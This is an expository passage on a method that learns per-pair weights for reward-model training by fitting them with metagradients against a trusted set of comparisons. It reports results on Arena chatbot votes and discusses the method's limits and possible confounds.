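### Weights learned from trusted comparisons

Driss and colleagues avoid judging labels by the model's own margins. They choose weights according to how well the resulting reward model predicts a trusted set of preferences. The method repeats three steps:

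1. Calculate a weight for every training pair. In one version, a simple formula predicts the weight from a numerical representation of the text, so it also works on new pairs.
2. Train the reward model for part of a full run, multiplying each pair's Bradley–Terry loss by its weight.
3. Calculate how a small change in each weight would have altered the loss on the trusted set, and adjust the weights to lower that loss.

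The derivative in the third step is called a metagradient because it passes through many steps of training. Driss and colleagues found that computing it over only one or a few steps made the method significantly worse. They suggest this may explain some earlier negative results with learned weights.

The first test used a reward model with 0.5 billion parameters, trained on the 155,577 votes from Arena, a site where users compare chatbots' answers. The trusted set contained 6,796 comparisons about mathematics, science and coding, labelled by qualified people or by programs that verify answers, and the test set contained another 6,796. Learned weights reduced the test loss to 0.578, about 15% below unweighted training. The unweighted loss was therefore about 0.68, barely better than the 0.693 of a model that always predicts 50%. TRAK, the best of the methods that select a subset of the data,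 reached 0.619.

This is good evidence that unequal weights can help on real human votes. It is weaker evidence about wrong labels, because a pair can warrant a low weight even when its label is correct. For example, a comparison of two poems may do little to improve a model's algebra. The weights also cannot be negative, so the method can ignore a label but not reverse it.

The trusted set gives the method information that noise corrections normally lack. It helps protect against self-confirmation, because a pair gains weight by improving predictions on outside data rather than by agreeing with the current model. In this form, the method requires thousands of trusted comparisons. To find out how much of the gain comes from giving wrong labels less weight, one could draw the trusted pairs at random from the same Arena votes and have several people judge them again. Both sets would then cover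 the same subjects, so the weights could not help just by favouring mathematics and science.
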